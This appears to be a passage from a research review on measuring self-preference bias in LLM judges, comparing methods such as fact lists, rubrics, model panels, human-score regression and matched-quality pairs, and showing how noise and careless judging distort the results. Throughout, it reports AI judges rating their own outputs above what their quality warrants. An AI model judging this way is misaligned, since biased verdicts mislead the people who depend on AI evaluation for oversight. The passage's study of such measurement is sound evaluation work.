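### Scoring a summary fact by fact

Counting facts can turn one broad judgment about a summary into many small ones. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, divided human-written reference summaries into short facts. Crowd workers then checked whether each fact appeared in the summaries written by 28 systems. If a reference contains $|A|$ facts and a summary includes $|A_s|$ of them, its score is

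$$f = \frac{|A_s|}{|A|}$$

People agree on these small questions much more than on overall quality. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers.

The score depends on who lists the facts. Suppose the fuller tram summary is the reference. One person might divide it into 11 facts, counting the result of the vote, the day of the vote, the trees and the parking separately. The brief summary includes four of these (the approval, the cost, the route and the opening date), so it scores 36%. Another person might treat the vote and its day as one fact, and the objection, the trees and the parking as another. That leaves eight facts, and the same summary scores 50%. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises this method for lacking a systematic definition of a fact, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge some subjectivity in the lists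 but argue that it shouldn't favour any system, because every system's summary is checked against the same list.

The choice of reference matters more. If the brief summary is the reference, both tram summaries include all four of its facts and score 100%. The researchers therefore also calculated a version that penalises summaries longer than the reference:

$$\tilde f = f \cdot \exp\!\left(\min\!\left(0,\ \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

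Here $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty (it is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha). The fuller tram summary has 64 words and the brief one 22, so with $\alpha = 2$ the fuller summary would fall from 100% to 38%. The researchers chose $\alpha$ so that scores no longer correlated with length. That treats longer summaries as no better on average than shorter ones, much as the statistical corrections for length bias did.

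Workers from the same pool also rated summaries by 12 systems from 1 to 5, once for how well the summaries covered the article and once without seeing the article. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.93 across systems, so seeing the article made little difference to which systems people preferred. The coverage ratings also had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length, but almost none (−0.09) with the length-adjusted fact scores.

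In a further comparison of four models, GPT-3 received the highest ratings but the lowest fact score, including only 27% of the reference facts. The researchers suspected that the raters liked its style and paid little attention to its content. But GPT-3 may also have included facts that the references left out. The raters scored the references lower than all four models, so the references are a questionable standard for what a summary should include.

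Liu, Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An earlier version of the method used several references and weighted some facts more heavily than others, but theirs uses one reference and counts every fact equally. With a single reference, one person's view of which facts to include becomes the standard, and the two retired analysts from the early contests would have set very different standards. Invented claims also don't affect the basic score, which counts only facts from the reference, and the score doesn't measure how well the summary reads.

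Evaluators could use such lists to test a judge for self-preference by asking it whether each fact appears in its own summary and in a rival's, then comparing its errors on the two. This would catch a judge that credits its own summary with missing facts, but not one that reports every fact correctly and then prefers its own summary because it gives the cost more weight than the route.

### Yes-or-no criteria

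A rubric is a list of criteria that an answer should meet. When each criterion has a yes-or-no answer, a judge doesn't have to give an overall verdict, which might leave less room for bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this with 12 models as both writers and judges. Some of the criteria came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as not using commas. Others were unit tests from LiveCodeBench, where the judge had to say whether code would pass.

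The study improves on the harmful rate by allowing for judges that are lenient with everyone:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

If a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own incorrect answers and 20% of other models' incorrect answers, its ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Ratios varied much more on LiveCodeBench, from 0.8 for Qwen3-235B to 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is because the model got 97% of its verdicts on code right. When a judge rarely passes other models' failures, passing a few of its own can produce a large ratio. Strong models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot, so the researchers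 grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so difficulty explains only part of it. For another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 among the hardest programs.

The study then used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, some of which cover subjective qualities such as tone. GPT-5 gave itself more than four extra points out of 100. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, which suggests that tests limited to checkable criteria could underestimate it. But these criteria have no answer key, and the study used a majority vote of five models as the reference. Judges may simply have disagreed with the panel about what good communication is.

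A judge's ratio on code also did not predict its ratio on the medical criteria: the correlation between the two rankings across the 12 judges was −0.08. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, favoured itself on code (1.34) but judged itself more harshly than others in the medical conversations (0.71).

Human verdicts on each criterion give a firmer reference. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote criteria for long professional reports and marked whether reports by three models met them. When other experts repeated some of this marking, agreement was very high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). The three models also served as judges, so their verdicts can be compared with the experts'. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge marked a criterion as met than the experts did.

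| Judge | On its own reports | On the other two models' reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | +3.0 | +1.15 | 1.85 |
| Grok 4 | +1.8 | +1.6 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.3 | −10.2 | 0.9 |

These differences are small. Even o3's difference may not all be self-preference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the reports, also overrated o3's reports by 0.65 points more than the others'. Wang, Jung and colleagues found that more reasoning generally increased judges' agreement with the experts but also increased their bias towards particular models, most often o3.

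Most criteria in *ProfBench* concern content and only 3% concern style, and each is specific enough to answer with a yes or no. A rubric of broad scores constrains a judge much less. Ansari and colleagues had their medical judges score answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and three other qualities, and self-preference persisted whether or not the judges used these scales.

High agreement on whether a report meets a criterion also doesn't show that the criterion belongs in the rubric. In *ProfBench*, one expert wrote the criteria for each task and weighted them from 1 to 4 by importance. Reviewers marked 41% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. A rubric for the tram article might require a summary to give the cost, the opening date and the residents' objections. The brief summary meets only the first two criteria, so it would meet the whole rubric if the third were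 removed. Nothing in the article determines whether the third should be included.

Bias can enter through the criteria even if every verdict is correct. Wang, Jung and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark of research reports for which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first by a wide margin, scoring above 48.5 out of 50 on all four of the benchmark's scales.

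## Using other judges or people as the measure of quality

Checking facts doesn't settle which of two accurate summaries is better, so many researchers use the opinion of a panel of other models or a group of people as the reference for quality. They call a judge biased if it rates its own answers higher than this reference does. Mistakes in the reference or ordinary mistakes by the judge can make a fair judge look biased or hide an unfair judge's bias.

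### The gold-judge score

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues used three models as the reference: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call this panel, which decides by majority vote, a gold judge. A judge's score is the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives the same answers:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{panel}}$$

In the logistic model from earlier, an unbiased panel's win rate depends only on the quality gap, so a positive score means the judge favours its own answers more than their quality justifies. The researchers took 500 examples from each of three datasets: AlpacaEval (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) and WMT19 (German text to translate into English). None of these involves summarisation. To limit length bias, they asked for answers of at most 200 words on the first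 two datasets.

The panel can reverse the conclusion that a judge's own win rate suggests. On AlpacaEval, this happened with the two large models mentioned earlier:

| Model | Win rate by its own verdicts | Win rate by the panel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 50.0% | 45.5% | +4.5 |

Qwen picked its own outputs more often than Llama picked its own. But compared with the panel, Qwen picked its own outputs slightly too rarely, and Llama picked its own too often. Both differences are small, though. If a judge and the panel disagree on 20% of 500 pairs, the 95% interval around the difference is about four percentage points either way.

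The largest differences were between small and large judges. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14B version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased and recommended them as judges.

They also compared the panel with human annotators, using 100 instructions and three pairs of models. The panel's win rates were within three points of the annotators' (66% against 63% for one model). The two agreed on only 74% of individual comparisons, but disagreements in opposite directions cancel in a win rate. The sample is too small to validate small scores. With 100 comparisons per pair of models and 26% disagreement, the true gap between the panel's and the annotators' win rates could be about ten points higher or lower than the measured gap. An error of that size could easily explain a score of 2.1 or 4.5, but not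 one of 41.7.

### Why a careless judge looks biased

A judge can get a high score without favouring itself at all. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for how a judge's mistakes distort a win rate. Let $\theta$ be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge picks its own answer when it is better, and $q_0$ the probability that it picks the rival's when that is better. The judge's win rate for itself is

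$$\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

A fair judge is equally accurate in both cases, so $q_1 = q_0 = p$. If the panel is always right, it gives the judge's answers a win rate of $\theta$, and the judge's score is

$$(1-p)(1-2\theta)$$

This is zero only if the judge never makes a mistake or its own answers should win exactly half the time. A judge that flips a coin ($p = 0.5$) scores 42 points if its answers should win 8% of the time. If they should win 80% of the time, it scores −30 and looks biased against itself.

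Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct competed with a model 140 times its size, so its 41.7 points could come entirely from careless judging. Roytburg and colleagues tested this using the same answers and panel verdicts. They took the prompts on which the panel preferred the rival's answer and measured how strongly the judge favoured its own losing answer. Then they replaced that answer with other models' answers that had also lost to the rival, and measured again. A careless judge should favour all of these losing answers about equally, whereas a self-preferring judge should favour its own more. These are the results for Qwen2.5 judges against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

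| Judge | Preference for its own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge chose at close to chance, whoever had written the losing answer. The excess is larger for the bigger judges, the opposite of what the gold-judge scores suggested. Some of it may not be bias, because two answers that the panel judged worse than the same rival may not be equally poor. If the 14B model's losing answers were better than the replacements, a fair judge would also prefer them. Roytburg and colleagues also warn that labels made by models may have their own biases, and recommend human labels for future work.

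Careless judging also complicates the evidence on remedies. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same "attractive" style, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test. Llama-3.1-8B's score against Llama-3.1-70B fell from 18.7 to 7.2, which they took as a sign that a shared style reduces self-preference. But Llama-3.1-8B picked its own answers about as often after the rewriting (49.8% of the time) as before it (49.5%), and a judge choosing at random would have shown almost the same fall in score. The score fell because the panel's win rate for those answers rose from 30.8% to 42.6%, perhaps because a stronger model had improved them.

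Something similar happened when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. Llama's score fell from 10.5 to 2.1, although the win rate it gave itself rose slightly, from 44.4% to 45.8%. The score fell because the win rate the panel gave Llama rose more, from 33.9% to 43.7%.

Dropping the pairs on which a judge contradicts itself can make a fair judge look biased. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdict changed with the order of the answers on 46% of pairs. On the rest, it picked its own answer 96.6% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the panel, and the researchers said this might indicate self-preference. But the panel's figure covers all the pairs. A judge is most likely to be consistent when one answer is clearly better, and Claude's answers were usually the better ones, so even a fair judge would probably exceed 88% on the pairs it judged consistently.

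### A regression on human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used people as the reference and tried to allow for differences in how judges use a scale. Some judges give high scores to everything, and some respond more weakly than people do to differences in quality. Neither habit is self-preference, but both can affect a simple comparison between a judge's scores and human ones. The researchers therefore fitted a regression, simplified here:

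$$\text{judge's score} = a_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{family}] + \eta_d + \text{error}$$

- $S$ is the average human score for the answer.
- $a_j$ is the judge's leniency, which raises or lowers all its scores equally.
- $\beta_j$ is its sensitivity, or how much its score rises when the human score rises by one point.
- $\gamma_j$ is its self-bias. The bracket is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 for all others.
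- $\lambda_F$ is its family bias, which applies to answers from other models by the same developer.
- $\eta_d$ allows for criteria on which judges in general score higher or lower than people.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8, a self-bias of 0.25 and no other adjustments. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge will score the one it wrote at 0.65 and the other at 0.40.

The study used 596 prompts. Of these, 200 were news articles to summarise, half from XSUM and half from CNN/DailyMail, and the rest were mostly open questions. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered every prompt and then judged all 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as completeness and faithfulness. Three trained raters scored each answer on the same criteria.

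GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-bias. Two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human scores predicted. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but the average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02, so a bias of this size could change which of them ranked higher.

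Most models showed less self-bias on summaries than on open questions. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain this, or that developers may have trained the judges on these older summarisation datasets in a way that corrected the bias. A third possibility is that the models' summaries differed less in quality than their answers to open questions, which would affect the measured self-bias if the human scores were noisy.

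### What a noisy reference does

The regression uses the human score as the measure of an answer's quality. Suppose this score is really the quality plus random error. The reliability $r$ is the share of the variation in human scores that comes from real differences in quality, among answers by the same author or group of authors. An answer with an unusually high human score probably has a positive error as well as high quality, so on average a judge that sees its true quality will rate it lower than the human score would suggest. The regression therefore underestimates the judge's sensitivity to quality, giving $r\beta$ instead of $\beta$.

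Now let $\Delta$ be the average quality gap between the judge's own answers and the other models'. The judge scores its own answers higher by $\gamma + \beta\Delta$. Rating errors average out over many answers, so the average human scores also show the gap $\Delta$, but the regression expects it to be worth only $r\beta\Delta$ to the judge. It attributes the rest to authorship:

$$\text{apparent bias} = \gamma + \beta\Delta - r\beta\Delta = \gamma + (1-r)\,\beta\,\Delta$$

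Suppose a fair judge ($\gamma = 0$) has a sensitivity of 1, its answers are better than the others by 0.5, and the human scores have a reliability of 0.6. The regression predicts that the judge will score its own answers 0.3 higher. The judge correctly scores them 0.5 higher, so the regression gives a self-bias estimate of 0.2. If its answers were worse by 0.5, the estimate for the same fair judge would be −0.2, and it would seem to score its own answers too low.

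Noise in the reference therefore makes strong models look biased towards their own outputs and weak models look biased against theirs. Careless judging has the opposite effect on gold-judge scores, making weak models look biased towards their own outputs. This may partly explain why Chen, Wang and colleagues found the most bias in the smallest judges, while Spiliopoulou and colleagues found it in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

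The reliability of the study's human scores can be estimated from how far the raters agreed. If Krippendorff's alpha is treated as the reliability of a single rater, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of three:

$$r = \frac{3\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

| Criterion | All three raters gave the same score | Alpha | Implied reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 67% | 0.47 | 0.73 |
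| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Logical correctness | 90% | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness | 83% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Logical robustness | 87% | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Average | 81% | 0.28 | 0.54 |

The raters gave identical scores most often on some of the criteria with the lowest alphas. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that alpha can be low despite frequent agreement when most answers get the same score, and they regard the 81% as the better sign of quality. It does show that large errors were rare. But if almost every answer deserves top marks, the regression has little real variation to use, and even rare errors can make up much of the variation in the scores. More experienced raters also scored 210 of the answers. The original scores fell within the range of the experienced raters' scores 91% of the time, but the correlation between the two groups'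 average scores was only 0.33.

When nearly all scores are high, quality gaps are small, which limits the false bias that noise can produce. However, the reported biases are just as small. With a reliability of 0.54 and a sensitivity of 1, a model whose answers are better by 0.05 would appear to have a self-bias of 0.023 even if it had none.

Some other results fit this explanation. When the researchers removed the weakest models' answers, the self-bias estimates shrank slightly, as expected if the strong models' lead over the rest had inflated them. The positive bias found for GPT-3.5 Turbo fits less well, since that model was one of the older ones. Noise also can't easily explain why Llama 3 8B marked down its own faithfulness, because the human raters saw little difference between the models on that criterion. The researchers acknowledge that variation between raters can inflate their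 estimates.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how general the problem is with the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which rise together because both rise with the temperature. In a simulation of 120 days, controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, only reduced it from 0.49 to 0.33. Ice cream sales appeared to be linked to drowning independently of temperature in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

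Larger samples make such false findings more common, because they shrink the margin of error around an estimate that is still wrong. Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false findings usually peak at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, because any effect is hard to detect with less reliable measurements, while the control works with more reliable ones.

They recommend statistical models that account for reliability. In the example of the fair judge, dividing the estimated sensitivity of 0.6 by the reliability of 0.6 recovers the true sensitivity of 1, and the false bias disappears. When the reliability is uncertain, researchers can report how low it would have to be for the bias to vanish. But this correction only removes the effect of random error, not of differences in taste between raters.

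### Human votes as an answer key

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a simpler measure. They took conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and treated each vote as correct. They defined bias as $q_1 - q_0$, where $q_1$ is how often the judge agrees with people who preferred its own answer and $q_0$ is how often it agrees with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes in its favour and 42.5% of those against it, for a bias of 0.52, the highest of eight models.

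Mistaken votes can produce a large bias on this measure as well. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, or 88%. If its answer was really better in 97% of them and voters picked the worse answer 10% of the time, GPT-4 would also get about 88% of the votes, but 78% of the votes against it would be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with nearly all the votes for GPT-4 and only 22% of those against, so its bias would be 0.78. With these numbers, GPT-4's measured bias of 0.52 would be no evidence of favouritism.

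Some of the disagreements were about style. When asked to list "the blue items", GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then listed common blue objects. GPT-3.5 only gave a list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own, but neither preference is clearly wrong.

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favour familiar text, so they measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, by about the same amount whether or not the judge had written the answer. The researchers couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, but if it behaves the same way, its score of 0.52 partly reflects a preference for predictable text, which would also benefit other models that write like it.

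Evaluators can also use human labels to correct a judge's results, but Fiedler shows that the correction can produce the wrong result. In a test on biology questions, he estimated a judge's error rates on one model's answers and used them to correct its results for another model's answers. The corrected comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. A judge that favours itself has different error rates on its own answers, so correcting its results requires human labels for those answers.

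### When the reference shares the judge's taste

If the panel's average bias towards the judge's answers is $b_{\text{panel}}$, the gold-judge score is roughly proportional to

$$b_{\text{judge}} - b_{\text{panel}}$$

when both biases are small. Suppose a judge wrote the fuller of the two accurate tram summaries and picks it because it likes detail. If the panel members like detail just as much, the score is zero. If the reference is a group of people who want phone alerts, the score is positive. The judge's behaviour is the same in both cases.

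Chen, Wang and colleagues justify averaging by assuming that the panel members' biases are small or vary around zero. They chose judges of different types from the panel models, but their Gemma 2 judge and the panel's Gemini 1.5 Flash are both from Google. If Gemini favours Gemma's answers, Gemma's self-preference will look smaller than it is.

Several studies suggest that models' mistakes and tastes often coincide even without a common developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how many independent votes a panel of $k$ judges is worth from the average correlation $\phi$ between their errors:

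$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.39 when they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. At that correlation, a panel of three is worth about 1.7 independent votes, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, so some of these apparent errors may have been differences in interpretation.

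Judges also give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as they do. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Every judge gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like its own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. But the researchers measured accuracy with the multiple-choice versions, which are an imperfect guide to the accuracy of the written answers, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect real differences in accuracy, as with the heat ratings.

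*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Summaries have no final answer to match, but a judge could similarly overrate a summary because it shares preferences with the model that wrote it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that LLM judges' ratings of a response's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Adding more such judges would not have brought the panel's ratings closer to the human ones.

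High agreement within a panel is hard to interpret for the same reason. The members of Chen, Wang and colleagues' panel agreed with one another on 81% to 86% of pairs, more often than the panel agreed with people (74%). The members might share tastes that people lack, but the figures also fit a panel whose members make independent errors and annotators who are often wrong. If each member independently picked the better answer 91% of the time, two members would agree on 84% of pairs and the majority would be right on 98%. Annotators who were right 75% of the time would then agree with the panel on 74% of pairs and with one another on about 63%, close to the 66% that *AlpacaFarm* reports. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges agreed with each other more than with human labels. It lists shared training and disagreement between raters among the possible causes,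 which it says its data can't separate.

Some methods adjust every judge towards the consensus. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to do this for ten judges without human labels. Before the adjustment, judges' scores for their own models ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average given by the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The judges' average correlation with human rankings also rose from 0.65 to 0.81, so in this case the consensus was a better guide than most individual judges. The researchers concede that if most judges share a bias, the consensus will be a "bias average". They model the adjustment mathematically as moving each judge's error towards the average error. If ten judges overrate a model by 30 to 70 points, averaging 50, such an adjustment can bring every judge's error close to 50 but can't reduce the average.

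Human scores are a better reference than other judges' scores when models share a taste that people don't. But the regression can still mistake a difference in taste between people and a judge for self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested the most obvious difference, a taste for length, by adding a separate length term for each judge. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores, and adding the length terms hardly changed the self-bias estimates. A different taste for length therefore probably didn't cause the result. The check doesn't cover tone, structure or choice of facts, which are harder to measure.

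They also replaced the human scores with scores from models. To avoid circularity, they set aside one model family at a time, removed its answers, and used its judges' average scores as the reference for the other models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, and Llama 3 8B still marked its own down, so a peculiarity of the human raters is less likely to explain the pattern. But the model scores are also noisy, so strong models could look biased under both references for the same reason. Neither reference would reveal a preference shared by the raters and the models. If they all give more credit for detail than a newspaper's readers would, both references will rate the fuller tram summary too highly for those readers, and a judge that makes the same mistake about its own summary will appear unbiased.

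## Comparing answers of matched quality

When a judge compares its own answer with another of equal quality, it has no fair reason to pick its own more often. In the logistic model, the quality gap is then zero and any remaining preference is bias. Panickssery and colleagues similarly defined self-preference as a judge scoring its own outputs higher than others' when people consider them no better, but they didn't limit their tests to such pairs. Other researchers have since tried to find pairs of equal quality, or to replace the judge's answer with a comparable one by another model and see whether the verdict changes. Both methods still require someone to decide which answers are comparable.

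### Pairs that two models score alike

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models as both writers and judges. Each model answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, such as a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, score every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The average of all these scores is the answer's quality.
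2. Two answers to the same prompt count as equal if their quality differs by at most 0.25, the smallest step on the scale.
3. The judge compares its own answer with each equal answer by another model, once in each order, and has to choose one. The researchers record how often it picks its own answer both times.
4. As a baseline, the judge compares pairs of other models' answers that are equal to each other and to its own. One answer in each pair is the "target", and the researchers record how often the judge picks the target both times.

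The self-preference score is the rate in step 3 minus the baseline. Scoring all 2,000 answers cost \$77.81, compared with an estimated \$5,000 or more for human annotators.

In one equal pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended soaking the showerhead in a bag of vinegar. Their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. The table shows results for six of the judges.

| Judge | Picks its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference score |
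|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −0.102 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

LongCat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score of the 20 judges and Claude the lowest. Eight favoured their own answers by a statistically significant margin, and nine favoured other models' answers. Sampling error can't explain the extremes, since the 95% interval runs from 0.259 to 0.350 for LongCat and from −0.270 to −0.183 for Claude.

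A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama-3.2-3B almost never gave the same verdict in both orders, so it had little chance to show a preference. To identify such judges, Yang and colleagues also tested each one on 100 pairs of answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Llama-3.2-3B picked the higher-scoring answer 51% of the time, close to guessing. Thirteen of the 20 judges reached 80%.

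### What the baseline corrects for

Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. Its definition prevents this. Every pair of outside answers counts twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, that answer is the target in one of the two entries, so the pair contributes one success out of two. If the verdict reverses with the order, the pair contributes none. So if $c$ is the share of outside pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders,

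$$\text{baseline} = \frac{c}{2}$$

whatever the judge's tastes are. The reported baselines fit this, since none of the 20 exceeds 0.434. (The paper reports 890 baseline comparisons for LongCat, while the definition would give over 7,000, so the researchers probably used a sample. If they chose the targets at random, the expected baseline is still $c/2$.)

This does correct for indecision. Suppose a judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped on 40% of pairs, and on the rest it picks its own answer and the rival's equally often. It then picks its own answer in both orders on only 30% of pairs, which looks like a bias against its own answers. The baseline is also 30%, so the score is correctly zero.

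But the score does not correct for a preference for some feature that the judge's own answers happen to have. A judge that always picks the longer answer, whoever wrote it, has a baseline of 0.50 because its verdicts never change with the order of the answers. If its own answer is longer in 81% of the equal pairs, its score is 0.31, about the same as LongCat's. If its own answer is longer in only 27% of them, its score is −0.23, about the same as Claude's. The same rule can therefore produce either extreme without any favouritism.

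The score can also mislead if a judge's verdicts are more or less consistent on pairs that include its own answer than on outside pairs. Suppose its verdicts are consistent on 80% of outside pairs but on only 60% of pairs that include its own answer, and that those 60% are split evenly between its own answer and the other one. Its score is then 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, although it favours neither side.

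Using other judges' verdicts on the same pairs as the baseline would remove at least the effect of tastes that judges share. If most judges pick LongCat's answer over an equally scored one, LongCat's own choice is weak evidence of favouritism. Ansari and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found self-preference in all eight of their medical judges, whereas nearly half of the judges in the matched comparison favoured other models' answers. The models and tasks also differed, so the choice of baseline may not be the only reason for the different results.

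### Equal by whose standards

The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average, and by more than 0.25 for about half of the answers. A tolerance of 0.25 is therefore smaller than the average disagreement between the scorers. Averaging the scores reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. When a strong model and a weak one get the same noisy score, the strong model's answer is probably better.

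Yang and colleagues checked the matching against people's judgments. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers, ten per prompt, into groups of indistinguishable quality. When choosing these answers, the researchers favoured ones with similar scores to make the check harder. In 79.8% of pairs, the scores matched the experts' groupings on whether the two answers were equal in quality.

That agreement rate is fairly high for difficult cases, but the method uses only the pairs that are equal according to the scores, and the overall rate doesn't show how often people agreed that those pairs were equal. If half of the pairs in the check were equal by score and all the disagreements were among them, people would have seen a difference in 40% of the pairs that the method treats as equal.

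Changing the tolerance from 0.25 made little difference. With tolerances from 0 to 0.75, LongCat's bias score stayed between 0.266 and 0.336, and Claude's between −0.228 and −0.196. The results could still depend on the quality scores from GPT-5 and Gemini, which were the same in every version. If these two models overrate Claude's answers, rival answers with equal scores are better than Claude's, and a fair judge would often prefer them. Claude's negative bias score could reflect this overrating, or it could mean that Claude is too hard on its own answers or judges by standards that it doesn't follow when writing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are relative to the two scoring models.

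The two accurate tram summaries tie when all the criteria have equal weight. Yang and colleagues also average their criteria with equal weights, so a similar method would give these summaries the same score. Suppose a judge with the editor's priorities wrote the brief one. It would pick that summary every time and appear biased, even though the editor, who wrote neither, would make the same choice.

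As a possible remedy, the researchers told four high-scoring judges to compare the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing. The judges' self-preference scores fell by 31.5% on average, mostly because LongCat's fell by 70%. But GPT-5 and Gemini had used the same five criteria to score the answers, so the new prompt may have brought the judges' standards closer to theirs without changing how the judges treat their own answers.

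The paper also reports results by type of task. These might have shown whether writing tasks produce more self-preference than factual ones, but the figures conflict. On text generation, for example, Gemma 3 27B scores −0.12 in one table and +0.117 in another.

### Matching summaries on SummEval

*SALIERI* (Lin, 2024), a master's thesis from National Taiwan University, applied matching to news summaries. Three small models judged summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, and Lin measured each judge's bias in the usual way, as its score for its own summaries minus a stronger model's score for them. Lin first showed that this measure depends on the quality of the summaries. Each judge wrote a normal summary of every SummEval article and then a deliberately poor one, with a few lines of emotional reaction and no details from the article. With GPT-4 as the stronger model, Llama 2 7B's measured bias rose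 from 0.32 on its normal summaries to 2.88 on its poor ones.

Llama 2 wrote both sets, so authorship can't explain the increase. As with the gold-judge scores, careless judging looks like bias.

Lin then had GPT-4 write summaries at five levels of quality. For each judge, he selected a set whose reference scores were close to those of the judge's own summaries, and measured how much higher the judge scored its own. Matching reduced the difference in measured bias between normal and poor summaries from 2.55 to 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, from 1.44 to 0.69 for Llama 3 8B and from 1.54 to 0.97 for Gemma 7B. On a second dataset, of general instructions, matching increased the difference for both Llama models.

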